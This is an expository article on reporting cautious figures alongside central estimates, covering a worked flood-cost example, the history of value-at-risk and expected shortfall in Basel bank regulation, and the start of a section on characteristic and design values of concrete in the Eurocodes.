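# Reporting cautious figures alongside central estimates: conventions in banking, engineering and emergency planning, and their use for AI risk

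## Central estimates, cautious figures and why institutions keep both

A central estimate is a figure from the middle of an analyst's expectations, usually the median or the mean. A cautious figure is deliberately chosen from the unfavourable side of the same expectations, for planning or setting a margin. Banks hold capital against losses worse than the ones they expect, engineers assume that steel is weaker than it usually is, and emergency planners prepare for epidemics larger than the most likely one. Some institutions in each field give the cautious figure its own name and keep it separate from the central estimate. People have only more recently asked whether estimates of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) should follow one of these conventions.

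### One flood, four numbers

A town expects a flood but does not know what it will cost. Its analysts describe their uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. They put the median at £10 million and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm at 1. The cost is as likely to exceed £20 million as to fall below £5 million, and has about a two-in-three chance of being between £3.7 million and £27 million. Most of the probability is at the low end, with a long tail of unlikely but very expensive floods.

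Several numbers can summarise these beliefs. The mode is the value at the peak of the curve, where outcomes are most concentrated. The median is the value that the cost is equally likely to fall above or below. The mean is the average over many imagined repetitions, and the rare ruinous floods pull it upwards. The 95th percentile is a quantile, a value that the cost stays below with a stated probability, here 95%. Each figure has an exceedance probability, which is the chance that the cost exceeds it.

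| Figure | Cost | Chance that the flood costs more | A use for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | £3.7 million | 84% | Naming one cost when only a near hit counts |
| Median | £10 million | 50% | Offering an even bet |
| Mean | £16.5 million | 31% | Budgeting for many such floods |
| 95th percentile | £52 million | 5% | Holding a reserve that will usually suffice |

Each of the four figures can be the right one to use. An insurer that covers 100 such floods, one in each of 100 unrelated towns, should expect to pay about £1.65 billion in total. If it charged each town the median, it would be about £650 million short. The treasurer of a single town, who must have cash ready, cares much more about the £52 million figure.

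An analyst who reports a "central" estimate could mean any of them. In 2006 the US Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, proposed a bulletin that asked agencies for central estimates of risk. It allowed three readings of the term: the mean of the distribution, an average of several estimates weighted by their plausibility, or any estimate that the agency judged most representative. For the flood, £16.5 million and £10 million would both have qualified, and an agency could have argued for £3.7 million. *Standards for Risk Assessment*, the National Academies' review of the bulletin, objected under the heading "Central Estimates of What?". It said that treating "central" and "expected" as synonyms was misleading, because an expected value in statistics is a mean, and it asked for precise terms in place of both.

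### Why some users want more than the median

Suppose the town is deciding how much to set aside. Any surplus sits idle, while any shortfall has to be covered by emergency borrowing, which costs more. At the median, an extra pound is as likely to be needed as to sit idle, so if a pound of shortfall is three times as bad as a pound of surplus, the extra pound is worth setting aside. The same reasoning applies to each further pound until the chance of needing it falls to one in four, which happens at the 75th percentile, £19.6 million. If a shortfall were nineteen times as bad as a surplus, it would be worth going up to the 95th percentile. Choosing a percentile therefore implies a judgement about how much worse a shortfall is than a surplus, whether or not anyone has made that judgement openly.

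The best single forecast depends on how errors are penalized, a standard result in statistics that *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out. The mean is best when the penalty grows with the square of the error, the median when it grows in proportion to the error's size, and a quantile above the median when underestimates are penalized more than overestimates. A forecaster therefore needs to know the penalty in advance or be told which quantity to report.

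Gneiting also simulated forecasting without a specified target. Three forecasters predicted a volatile asset price 100,000 times. One knew how the price was generated and gave its true mean each day, another always answered 5, and the third always answered 0.05. The constant 0.05 had the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97 for the informed forecaster, and the constant 5 did best by relative error. The informed forecaster had made no mistake, but neither measure is designed to assess forecasts of the mean.

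### What a reader loses when the caution is secret

An analyst who knows that the town fears a shortfall might quietly report £20 million as "our estimate". A reader cannot tell from that number what the analyst believes. It could be roughly the 75th percentile of the distribution above, the median of a more pessimistic colleague, or the 95th percentile of an optimistic one whose median is £3.9 million. The insurer who wants a mean cannot compute it, and a council that adds its own margin may compound the caution and end up with a figure far more extreme than anyone intended.

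Readers need the central estimate even when they are told which percentile a cautious figure represents, because the same figure can go with very different medians. If a lognormal distribution has a 95th percentile of £52 million, its median is £23 million when the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, £10 million when it is 1, and £1.9 million when it is 2.

When forecasters don't state which quantity they are reporting, a long enough track record can partly reveal it. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, developed a method that compares a series of forecasts with the outcomes and infers which quantile or similar quantity the forecaster was reporting. They applied it to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth and to rainfall forecasts for London, and found a tendency to overstate when extreme events were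 expected. Even with unlimited data, the method cannot distinguish a forecaster who reports the mean from one who reports the median if the distributions are symmetric, because the two values are then the same.

*Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) also tested the Federal Reserve's growth forecasts, using 192 quarterly forecasts from 1967 to 2015. The forecasts were consistent with means, but not with medians or modes, when compared with the first and second published versions of the growth figures. When compared with the latest revised figures, they were consistent with medians too. Even 48 years of data on one of the best-documented forecasters in the world therefore didn't settle whether its forecasts were means or medians, and a town planning for a single flood has no comparable record to test.

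Keeping only openly cautious figures can hide improvements in safety. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on conservative assumptions and a "maximum credible accident", and estimated the remaining risk by imagining accidents beyond it. According to the National Academies, improvements in reactor design changed those accident estimates very little, because the methods could not reflect a lower probability of accidents. The desire to measure such improvements led to probabilistic risk assessment, and the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 aimed to be realistic where earlier work had been conservative.

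### Three kinds of cautious figure

The simplest kind of cautious figure is a quantile of an outcome. The flood's £52 million is an example, since the analysts' beliefs imply a 5% chance of a larger bill.

A cautious figure can also be an upper bound on a poorly known parameter, which is different from a high percentile of the outcome. If the £10 million median came from records of 24 past floods, and the spread were known, the analysts could be 95% confident that the true median was below about £14 million. That figure is cautious for the median but hardly cautious for the next flood, which would have a 37% chance of costing more than £14 million if the median were £10 million. With a hundred past floods, the bound on the median would shrink to about £11.8 million, but the 95th percentile of the cost would stay near £52 million, because more records would not make floods any less varied.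 Statisticians call the differences between floods "variability" and the lack of knowledge about the median "uncertainty". In health regulation, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has put a "plausible upper bound" of this kind on the cancer risk of a chemical. According to the National Academies, the agency took the matching lower bound to be zero unless direct evidence from humans indicated otherwise.

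A pessimistic scenario describes how things could go badly and puts numbers on the outcome, often without giving a probability. The town might imagine that its embankment fails at night during a record storm, and estimate the cost at £80 million. The UK's reasonable worst-case scenario is of this kind, as is H++, a sea level scenario in the Environment Agency's *Flood risk assessments*, the official guidance for planners in England. H++ assumes a rise of 1.9 metres by 2100, while the highest of the ordinary allowances, at the 95th percentile, reaches only 1.62 metres by 2125. The agency attaches no percentile to H++ and tells planners to use it as a sensitivity test, to check how a large project would fare if the sea rose that far.

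A published figure can be central in one respect and cautious in another. The Environment Agency (2022) took its "central" allowance for heavy rain from the median of a high-emissions scenario in which the world warms by 4°C or more, so the figure is a central estimate within a scenario that is on the pessimistic side. The agency's 95th percentile for river flow is the level exceeded by 5% of the climate projections in its range. The chance that the actual flow will exceed that level could be higher or lower than 5%, because the projections might all err in the same direction.

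"Conservative", the usual word for all of this, has several meanings. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), it can describe the choice of question, such as studying only the most exposed group, or the way assessors handle uncertainty in the answer. The second use itself has two meanings, only one of which is that the result very probably lies on the safe side of the truth.

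### What a full label contains

A reader can use a cautious figure safely if the report also states what kind of figure it is, its probability, its time horizon, its intended use and the central estimate. A full label for the flood figure might read "£52 million, the 95th percentile of the cost of one flood (5% chance of a higher cost), for any flood before 2036, for sizing the emergency reserve; median £10 million, mean £16.5 million."

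The label on a figure should state clearly what its probability refers to, including whether that is a number or a qualitative conclusion, as EFSA instructs its assessors to do. If a figure has no probability, as with H++, the label should state that. The time horizon matters because small chances accumulate. A water level with a 5% chance of being exceeded in any one year has about a 40% chance of being exceeded at least once in ten years, if the years are independent.

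England's river allowances are almost fully labelled. The Environment Agency publishes a "central" allowance at the 50th percentile, a "higher central" one at the 70th and an "upper end" one at the 95th, along with the share of projections above each. It assigns the central allowance to most development in flood zones, the higher central one to essential infrastructure and the upper end one to credible maximum scenarios. For sea level, the same guidance gives only the 70th and 95th percentiles, not the median. Similarly, under the Welsh Government's *Climate change allowances and flood consequence assessments* (2026), local planners generally assess flood risk with central estimates and may have to test against the upper end at a further stage.

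A cautious figure is sometimes enough on its own. NASA's limits for chemicals in spacecraft air and water are protective values, given without a central estimate or range. The engineers who design the life-support systems had asked for a single number to aim at. The National Academies used the case to show that an assessment's purpose affects what it should report. The supporting documents still explain the uncertainties and how NASA derived each value. For most published risk figures, it is harder to predict who will read them and whether a cautious figure alone will meet their needs.

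### Who should weigh the cost of error

The label is based on the assumption that analysts can describe a risk and leave others to decide how cautious to be. Philosophers of science have debated this assumption since the 1950s.

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also argued that scientists cannot avoid this judgment by reporting only a probability, because settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it has that value.

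Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to the people who use them. A batch of polio vaccine may be safe enough to give to monkeys but not to children. No single verdict on the batch can serve both the veterinarian and the physician, and applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist gives both of them the same probability, each can decide whether to use the vaccine. Jeffrey denied that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about it, but conceded that Rudner's objection was among the weightiest against this view of science. The view also required a satisfactory theory of probability, which Jeffrey did not claim to have.

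*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) replies that scientists make consequential choices before they have a probability to report. They choose methods, classify data and interpret results, and can err at each step with foreseeable consequences. The paper's main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue in 1978, in 1980 for the EPA and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists in 1990 settled their disagreements by majority vote. Classifying the borderline cases as harmless makes dioxin look safer and lax regulation more likely, while classifying them as cancers has the opposite effect. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have removed this choice, because the slides from the two higher doses showed recognisable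 signs of liver poisoning.

If Douglas is right, a figure labelled "median" can still have caution or leniency built into the counts behind it. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends Jeffrey's side by proposing that assessors run several models, vary the doubtful inputs and pass the whole spread of results to a decision analysis where the values are explicit. For the rat livers, assessors would report the risk under both a strict and a lenient reading of the slides. This seems a good answer when the doubtful choices are few and visible, but a weaker one when an assessment contains hundreds. MacGillivray adds that regulators often fix such choices by rule, which moves responsibility for weighing errors from the individual analyst to the institution that writes the rule.

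## Value-at-risk and expected shortfall in bank regulation

In bank supervision, institutions set the degree of caution by rule. Since the end of 1997, supervisors in the main financial centres have let large banks calculate a cautious figure for their own trading losses every working day, and have used it to set how much capital the banks must hold. Capital is the money from shareholders and similar long-term sources that absorbs losses before depositors suffer them. Because a bank learns its trading result every evening, supervisors can compare the cautious figure with the actual result about 250 times a year, far more often than flood planners can check theirs.

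### From a daily estimate to a capital charge

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the amount that a bank's trading losses should not exceed over a stated period, with a stated probability. Suppose a bank holds £100 million of shares, and their daily returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, or £1 million. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time. The 99% one-day VaR is therefore £2.33 million, and the bank should lose more than that on one day in a hundred.

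If returns on different days are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation over ten days is √10 (about 3.16) times the daily one, and the ten-day VaR is £7.4 million.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from the leading economies, based a capital rule on VaR in 1996. According to the Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), a bank that used its own model had to hold capital equal to the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the past sixty business days. The bank had to calculate VaR at the 99% level for a ten-day price movement. If nothing about the £100 million portfolio has changed for sixty days, the capital charge is about £22 million.

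| Step | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and median daily result | £0 | The bank's estimate |
| Standard deviation of the daily result | £1 million | The bank's estimate |
| 99% one-day VaR | £2.33 million | A quantile of the estimated distribution |
| 99% ten-day VaR | £7.4 million | The same quantile over a longer period |
| Capital charge | £22.1 million | A multiplier of 3, set by the Committee |

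Under the bank's model, the chance of losing more than the last amount, £22.1 million, in ten days is less than one in a hundred billion. The multiplier is there because the model may be wrong. The Basel Committee gave several reasons for it: market prices make large moves more often than a normal distribution implies, volatility can change abruptly, models leave out trading during the day and exceptional events, and banks use simplified methods to value complicated instruments. The charge also had to cover losses that built up over a longer bad period.

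Many banks objected that their models were precise and that multiplying their results by three would remove the incentive to use them. The Basel Committee (1996) kept the factor of three after estimates from several major banks' actual portfolios indicated that the models would still generally lead to lower capital requirements than the standard formula.

The Committee did not derive the multiplier of three, but probability theory indicates how much error it allows for. For any symmetric distribution with a finite standard deviation, the chance of a loss more than *k* standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/(2*k*²). This limit is 1% when *k* is 7.07, which is almost exactly three times 2.33. If a bank has the standard deviation right, three times its VaR will cover at least about 99% of outcomes, even if it has misjudged the shape of the distribution, provided the distribution is symmetric.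 The guarantee does not hold if the bank has the standard deviation wrong, as many banks did in 2007.

### How supervisors count the bad days

A backtest compares past cautious figures with what then happened. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out a simple version. Each evening the bank calculates a 99% VaR for the next day. The test uses one day rather than ten because traders change the portfolio too much over ten days for the comparison to be meaningful. If the next day's loss is larger than the VaR, that day is an exceedance. Every quarter, the bank counts the exceedances in the most recent 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce 2.5 on average.

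The count will vary by luck. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceedances under an accurate model follows the binomial formula, C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250−*k*). The chance of none at all is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The Committee put up to four exceedances in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone and ten or more in a red zone. Its probability tables give these chances for models of different quality:

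| Share of days the VaR really covers | Exceedances expected | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model leaves the green zone about one year in nine. A model with twice the expected number of exceedances stays in the green zone 44% of the time, and one with three times the expected number does so 13% of the time. If returns are normally distributed, the latter model's VaR, which covers 97% of days instead of 99%, is 1.88 standard deviations instead of 2.33, or about a fifth too low.

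Moving the boundary would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other, so the Basel Committee used three zones instead of a single pass mark. In the yellow zone, the supervisor asks for more information and usually raises the multiplier. The increase is meant to bring the charge back to a 99% standard. Five exceedances in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and under a normal distribution the 99th percentile is about 13% higher than the 98th, so a multiplier of 3 should rise by about 0.4. Ten exceedances raise it to 4. The Committee acknowledged that the test could not reliably separate good models from bad ones, but preferred it to a supervisor's judgement alone.

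The formula also treats each day as independent. A bank could have 25 exceedances in a decade, all in one autumn, and its total would still match the expected average of 2.5 a year.

### Too cautious in calm years

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001) published the first evidence on models in real use in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* They obtained confidential daily figures for six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. The banks' records covered 3,640 days in total, so accurate VaRs would have produced about 36 exceedances, but there were 16. One bank had none, and at four of the six the average VaR was at least 1.6 times the loss it should have matched.

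Fourteen of the 16 exceedances came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. At one bank, the losses exceeded the VaR by an average of more than four standard deviations of its daily results. The VaRs were therefore too high most of the time and too slow to rise when markets became turbulent.

Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' models with a much simpler GARCH model, which used no data on the banks' holdings. It forecast each bank's volatility from the bank's own past profits and losses, and raised the forecast after large movements. Its VaRs were lower on average, had an exceedance rate of about 1% and adjusted faster in 1998. The banks' models had to cover thousands of market prices and tens of thousands of positions, which required approximations. These approximations seem to have cancelled out the advantage of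 using portfolio data.

Part of the caution came from the way banks added up their risks. Several banks calculated a VaR for each part of the business and summed them, as regulations required of banks that calculated VaR by part. Suppose two desks have independent, normally distributed results and a 99% VaR of £2.33 million each. The sum is £4.65 million, but the 99% VaR of the two desks together is only £3.29 million. The sum is their 99.95% VaR. With four such desks, the chance of a loss beyond the sum is about one in 600,000. This is an example of compounded caution, in which several cautious inputs combine to give a result far more extreme than any of them.

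Fees and commissions also made the VaRs look more cautious than they were. Banks counted this steady income in their daily results but left it out of the VaR. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its results, the average exceedance rate rose to nearly 1%, although three banks' VaRs remained very cautious. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks were still validating their models with results that included fees and intraday trading, and that this could lead supervisors to accept faulty models.

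The backtest gave banks a reason to be cautious, because supervisors penalised too many exceedances but not too few. Manganelli's *Comments on “How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?”* (2001) lists this asymmetry among the causes of the high VaRs. The banks with the highest VaRs relative to their losses also had less modelling experience, and may have trusted their models less.

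Canadian banks were even more cautious. Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, studied the six largest over 7,354 trading days and found two exceedances where 74 were expected. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%, and attributed this to extreme caution and too little allowance for diversification. Neither the banks nor the regulators would supply the data, so the researchers wrote software to read the daily values off graphs in annual reports. In an earlier version of the work, *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?*, Wang and Deng (2006) compared their reconstructed graphs with the published ones and found them almost identical, and such small reading errors could hardly explain the gap between two exceedances and 74.

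A bank that overstates its VaR holds more capital than the rule intends, and readers of its annual report cannot tell how much risk it is taking. The backtest alone would not have revealed the overstatement, because it would have put six banks in the green zone year after year.

### Too low in the crisis

The pattern of 1998 recurred on a larger scale in 2007. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examined daily figures from five large US banks, in most cases from the early 2000s until after the main events of the financial crisis. Before June 2007 there were almost no exceedances, and the average VaR was roughly twice the loss it was supposed to match. After that, the VaR was too low on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks, on 5% at a fourth and on 10% at the fifth. A rate of 10% means 25 exceedances a year, and ten are enough to put a bank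 in the test's red zone.

At the two worst banks, the average VaR during the crisis was at most 30% of the loss the banks actually exceeded on one day in a hundred. Even three times the average VaR would have been less than that loss.

Most of the five banks used historical simulation, in which a bank calculates what its current portfolio would have gained or lost on each day of the past few years and takes the VaR from the worst 1% of those days. The banks' data went back three years on average, and they added new market data with an average delay of about a month. As a result, their VaRs changed mainly over periods longer than a quarter, much more slowly than the size of their daily gains and losses. GARCH models again did better, with fewer exceedances and no clustering, but they also underestimated the losses in the crisis and overreacted to single bad days.

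Over the whole period, including the calm years, four of the five banks had exceedance rates that a standard test could not distinguish from 1%. Averages were just as misleading in a larger sample. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports from large banks in the US, Europe and Canada. An accurate 99% VaR should produce 0.63 exceedances a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. VaR was too high in the first and last periods and too low in the middle one, and these errors largely offset each other in the overall average.

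Slow models explain some of this, but Begley and colleagues think that banks also lowered their VaRs on purpose. A bank that reports a lower VaR needs less capital at once, and if it then has too many exceedances, it has to hold more only later, perhaps when capital is easier to raise. The temptation should be strongest when a bank is short of capital, and the data fit that prediction. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceedances in the next quarter. The analysis compared each bank with itself over time and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter.

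Banks with bad models could also have lost money, run short of capital and kept having exceedances without deliberately under-reporting their risk. To test this explanation, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the boundary between four and five exceedances. A bank that has just entered the yellow zone already faces much of the penalty, so it has less to lose from another exceedance. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many exceedances in the following quarter as banks just below it. A bank's model is unlikely to become much worse between its fourth exceedance and its fifth. However, exceedances cluster, so a bank with five might have more exceedances later than a bank with four even if it reported honestly. The comparison makes deliberate under-reporting likely, but it does not measure how much of the crisis record under-reporting explains.

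Banks had many legitimate ways to lower the figure. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, holding period and length of data a bank chose, and that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods.

The best-known case of a convenient model change is JPMorgan's in 2012. The bank's Chief Investment Office had built a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers get into difficulty. In January the office's VaR exceeded its limit, and at the end of the month the bank introduced a new VaR model for the office. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach while the position kept growing. The trades eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

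JPMorgan returned to the old model in May 2012 and roughly doubled the office's published average VaR for the first quarter. Its inquiry later found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. Outsiders could not have detected any of this from the published VaR. A bank that changes its method can make its risk appear to fall unless it reports the old and new figures side by side.

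### Losses beyond the quantile

Even a perfectly accurate VaR leaves out how large the worst losses are. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a market crash. Over the period the VaR covers, there is a 99.5% chance that the trader keeps a small premium and a 0.5% chance that the bank must pay £50 million. The 99% VaR is zero, or slightly better because of the premium, and it would be the same if the payment were £5 billion.

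David Einhorn, a hedge fund manager, argued in 2008 that this makes VaR useless when it matters, like an airbag that always works except in a crash. It also rewards traders for taking the remote but enormous risks that the figure leaves out.

Nassim Taleb, an options trader, had raised a broader objection in a 1997 debate in the magazine *Derivatives Strategy*. He doubted that anyone could estimate the probability of rare market events from past data, and thought a misleading number was worse than none, just as a pilot is safer looking out of the window than trusting a faulty altimeter. Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who wrote a standard textbook on VaR, replied that VaR was meant to show the rough size of a firm's bets, not the worst possible outcome. He said managers at several firms that collapsed in the 1990s had never asked for even that rough figure. He wanted firms to use VaR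 alongside position limits and other controls.

Later evidence partly supports both Jorion and Taleb. Before the crisis, the VaRs that O'Brien and Szerszen studied were much too high, but at most of the banks they rose and fell with the size of the next day's gain or loss, as Jorion's argument requires. This continued during the crisis at three of the five banks but stopped at the two with the largest losses. A manager at either of those two who watched the VaR for changes in risk would have learned very little from it, which is closer to the situation in Taleb's altimeter analogy.

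VaR can also make a safer portfolio look riskier. Suppose a bank lends £10 million to one borrower, who has a 0.9% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. The chance of a loss is below 1%, so the 99% VaR is zero. If the bank instead lends £5 million to each of two such borrowers, whose defaults are independent, the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.991², or 1.79%. This is above 1%, so the VaR rises to £5 million, even though a £10 million loss is now about a hundred times less likely.

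### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss across a stated share of the worst cases. A 97.5% ES averages the worst 2.5%. The trader who sells crash insurance loses £50 million in 0.5% of cases and almost nothing in the other 2%, so the ES is about £10 million. If the £50 million loss were £5 billion, the ES would be about £1 billion.

ES also avoids the problem with the two loans, because it can never give two positions together a higher figure than the sum of their separate figures, while VaR can. At the 99% level, the single £10 million loan has an ES of £9 million, because nine tenths of the worst 1% of cases are defaults. With two loans of £5 million, the ES falls to about £5 million. At the 97.5% level, the ES is £3.6 million either way, because the worst 2.5% of cases include every possible default.

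When the Basel Committee replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% ES as the basis of its capital rule for trading, it chose a level that would change little for ordinary portfolios. Under a normal distribution, the ES in standard deviations is the height of the standard bell curve at the quantile divided by the share of cases beyond it. The 97.5% quantile is 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, where the curve's height is 0.0584, so the ES is 0.0584/0.025, or 2.34 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for the 99% VaR. For the £100 million of shares, the two figures differ by about £11,000.

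The 97.5% ES exceeds the 99% VaR by more when a bank is more exposed to rare, extreme losses. Suppose a holding of shares has a daily standard deviation of £1 million and its returns follow a Student *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails than a normal distribution. The 99% VaR is then £2.65 million and the 97.5% ES is £2.82 million.

Default risk is an exception to the change from VaR to expected shortfall. Banks that model the risk of sudden defaults in their trading portfolios still calculate it with VaR, at 99.9% over one year. The two loans in the example carry this kind of risk, and the same reversal can occur at the 99.9% level if each borrower's chance of default is just under 0.1%.

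### Why banks still backtest VaR

A bank can check a VaR forecast each day by seeing whether the loss exceeded it. It cannot check ES this way, because ES is an average over days that rarely occur. In 250 trading days, only about six should fall in the worst 2.5%. If a bank forecasts an ES of £2.5 million and its six worst losses are £2.5 million each, the forecast looks perfect. If one of the six had been £10 million instead, the average would have been £3.75 million and the forecast would look a third too low. The number of VaR exceedances would be the same in both cases.

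ES is also hard to estimate when losses have fat tails, which is when it is most useful. O'Brien and Szerszen calculated it for their five banks in several ways. The methods mostly agreed before the crisis but differed much more during it, above all for the two banks with the most extreme losses. One estimate they examined in detail was reasonably close to the average loss on exceedance days in the calm years but too low in the crisis. Replacing VaR with ES therefore does not fix slow or mistaken models, although it stops banks from ignoring the far tail altogether.

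Gneiting also proved that no penalty for errors makes ES the best forecast, whereas such penalties exist for the mean and for quantiles. Supervisors therefore cannot rank banks' ES forecasts with a simple score, as they could with VaR forecasts. They can still check whether a bank's ES forecasts are acceptable, although some researchers at first took Gneiting's result to mean that nobody could backtest ES. Acerbi and Székely proposed tests for this in 2014, and Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that a score can be designed for VaR and ES reported together.

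*In-depth introduction*, an article on ES in the trade magazine *Risk*, reported that some found it odd that regulators planned to adopt ES but keep backtesting VaR. The rules still combine the two. Under the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, in effect since January 2023, each bank compares its daily results with a one-day 99% VaR for the whole bank. The zones are the same as in 1996, except that yellow is now called amber. The multiplier now starts at 1.5 and rises to 1.7 after five exceedances and 2 after ten.

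Each trading desk must also pass its own test at two confidence levels. A desk with more than 12 exceedances of its 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 of its 97.5% VaR, loses permission to use the bank's model and must use the standard formula. An accurate model would average 2.5 exceedances a year at the 99% level and about six at the 97.5% level, so only very poor models fail. A day on which the bank fails to calculate its profit or loss, or its VaR, counts as an exceedance, so the bank has no incentive to omit data for days with large losses.

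Banks must compare their value-at-risk estimates with their actual daily results, and again with the results they would have had if they had made no trades since the previous evening. Each comparison counts the days when losses exceeded the estimate, and the higher count applies. Both sets of results now exclude fees and commissions, which hid weak models in the 1990s. Trading desks face a further test of whether the model's daily profits and losses resemble those in the bank's accounts.

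All of this tests the model that produces the ES, but not the ES figure used to set capital. That figure describes a bad year and often covers periods much longer than a day, so most ordinary days provide almost no evidence about whether it is right.

### Calibrating to a bad year

After the crisis, regulators concluded that a VaR based on recent data would be lowest just before trouble started. In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second capital charge, called stressed VaR. Banks had to estimate what their current portfolio would lose if markets behaved as they had in a year of severe stress, such as 2007–2008, and hold capital for this figure in addition to the ordinary one.

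The ES rule is based mainly on a bad year. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to search back to at least 2007 for the twelve months that would have been worst for its current portfolio. Some of the prices that affect a modern portfolio did not exist in 2008, so the bank may use a smaller set of prices with a long history, as long as they account for at least 75% of the current ES. It then scales the result up. If the current ES is £8 million with every price and £6.4 million with the smaller set, and the smaller set gives £16 million in the bad year, the stressed ES is £16 million × 8/6.4, or £20 million.

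The rule also allows for the time it takes to sell. The basic period is ten days, which applies to the prices of large companies' shares and the main currencies. It is 20 days for small companies' shares, 60 for the credit spreads of companies with weak credit ratings and up to 120 for some complicated risks. For a portfolio with only one kind of risk, the ES grows with the square root of the period, so the 60-day figure is about 2.4 times the ten-day figure. The rule gives only partial credit for diversification. Half of the charge assumes that gains in one class of risk, such as shares, can offset losses in another, such as interest rates, and the other half adds the classes together.

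Suppose the £100 million of shares are in large companies and were three times as volatile in the worst year as they are now. The ten-day 97.5% ES is £7.4 million in current conditions and £22.2 million in the worst year. With a multiplier of 1.5, the charge is about £33 million, compared with £22 million under the 1996 rule. The charge for equally volatile shares in small companies would be about £47 million.

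The 97.5% level, the choice of the worst year and the multiplier all make the £33 million figure more cautious. Nobody has attached a probability to the combination, so it would be a mistake to call the result "a 97.5% figure". But each element is visible, so a supervisor can remove or change one without guessing what the bank really expects.

Banks disclose less detail to the public. Under the Basel Committee's *Revisions to market risk disclosure requirements* (2021), banks must describe how their ES models work, how often they update the data and which period they searched to find the worst year. The Committee dropped a proposed table describing individual trading desks after banks said it might reveal their strategies and users said a checklist of each desk's instruments and risks would not be very informative.

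Basel standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them, and the largest financial centres have been slow to adopt this one. The European Commission has postponed the new market-risk requirements twice, most recently in June 2025, to 1 January 2027. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority chose the same date for most of its version, but in July 2025 it proposed delaying the part on banks' own models until 1 January 2028. US agencies proposed an ES-based rule in July 2023, met strong opposition from banks and announced in September 2024 that they would revise it. Until the new rules take effect in each jurisdiction, banks there that use their own models continue to calculate their market-risk capital from VaR and stressed VaR.

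## Characteristic and design values in engineering

Structural engineers can learn from collapses less often than banks can learn from daily trading results, so they also test samples of their materials. Contractors cast small cylinders from the concrete delivered to a site, let them harden for 28 days and crush them. The Eurocodes, Europe's common standards for structural design, use the scatter in such test results to derive two cautious figures with different uses, the characteristic value and the design value, and keep the mean alongside them.

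### Three strengths for one concrete

Concrete of class C30/37 is common in buildings. The two numbers are its characteristic strengths in megapascals (MPa, or newtons per square millimetre), 30 when tested as cylinders and 37 when tested as cubes, which give higher readings. Engineers work with three values of the cylinder strength.

| Value | Strength | How engineers obtain it | What they use it for |
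|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38 MPa | Characteristic strength plus 8 MPa | Stiffness, and so deflection |
| Characteristic | 30 MPa | 5% quantile of the strength | Specifying and testing the concrete |
| Design | 20 MPa | Characteristic strength divided by 1.5 | Checking against collapse |

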